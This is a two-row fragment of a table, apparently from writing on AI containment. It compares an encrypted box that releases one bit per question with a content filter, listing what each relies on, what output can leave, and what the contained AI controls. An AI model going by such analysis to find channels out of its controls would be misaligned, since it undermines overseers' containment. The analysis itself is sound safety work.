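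| Encrypted box with a one-bit filter | The encryption, the checker and the axioms | One bit per question | Whether to submit a proof it has | Questions with a formal statement, but more slowly |
| Content filter | The filter's ability to recognise harm | Any text that passes | Any text that passes | Requests where harm is easy to recognise |
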